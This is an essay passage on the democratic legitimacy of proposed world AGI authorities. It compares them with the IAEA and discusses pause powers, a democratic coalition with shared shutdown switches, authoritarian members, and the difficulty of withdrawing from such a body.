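The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, raises fewer democratic objections than a world AGI authority would because it has less power. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board of 35 countries can report it to the UN Security Council, but governments decide what to do next. Voters in democratic countries can therefore hold their own leaders responsible for sanctions or a war.

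Governments have sometimes done too little to help the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, or ignored them. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In March 2003 the agency said it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the United States invaded Iraq later that month.

Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's board, but two countries can shut out the rest far more easily than 35 can. They also let their technical body order a pause when a training run looks dangerous, a power the IAEA lacks. They do this because someone could copy a finished AI model in hours, whereas turning plutonium into a bomb takes long enough that the IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month.

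A weaker body could still be useful. The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) describes a proposal to the UN General Assembly for a global observatory that would track AGI research and warn governments of dangers, along with an international system for certifying safe AGI. An observatory would leave decisions with governments, so the democratic objection to it would be slight, but it could not stop a government that ignored its warnings.

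### When some members are not democracies

Moravcsik could defend the EU by pointing to elected governments at every step of its decision-making. That defence fails where people cannot vote their government out. Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined the Shanghai organisation on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Those governments' signatures are weak evidence of what Iranians, Sudanese or Vietnamese people want.

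Leaving such governments out also has drawbacks. A treaty without China would not bind the country most likely to overtake the United States. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because each member would demand protection against the others. But the nine founders contain only about 9% of the world's population, and Forethought itself calls the arrangement unjust to most of the rest of the world. A founder could also stop being a democracy after joining. Under the Intelsat plan, the United States would keep its 52% even if it stopped holding fair elections.

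A democracy could accept an authoritarian government having a say over limits on AI but refuse it a say over an AI system's values, because the first seems easier to justify. If China and the United States can each block a dangerous training run, people everywhere gain some protection, including Chinese citizens, who have no vote on the matter. If the Chinese government could help choose the political values of an AI system that Americans had to use, Americans could do little about it through their own elections.

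### When no one can safely leave

Consent means more when a country can withdraw it. Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 and left in January 2020, at some economic cost but without fear of attack. Leaving an AGI authority could be much worse. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to countries outside their treaty, and they describe superintelligence built by any such country as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". A country that left might face sanctions and sabotage even if it only wanted to train medical models.

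Powerful countries could leave a world AGI authority more easily than weak ones could. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A newly elected president could therefore take the United States out of an authority whose policy American voters could not change. The threat of withdrawal alone would give a president influence over the authority that New Zealand's prime minister would not have.

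The Intelsat plan is designed to constrain its strongest member, the United States. Half the data centres would be there, but every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the project's data centres down. If technically possible, the model would be split into encrypted parts, and nobody could use it without the agreement of six of the nine founders. These measures would make it harder for a US president to seize the system. But if each founder could use the switches alone, any of them could threaten to shut down a system the others relied on.

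Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, because its governing board would probably have the final say over the rules its AI follows. Countries might then depend on the project as heavily as Congress could come to depend on an operating board, and they would have little choice but to stay.

Forethought's treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Members could then reconsider, but possibly only after the project had had AGI for several years. By then a small country that disliked the permanent terms might have no safe way to refuse them. It would have a better chance of refusing if the founders settled those terms before anyone built AGI.
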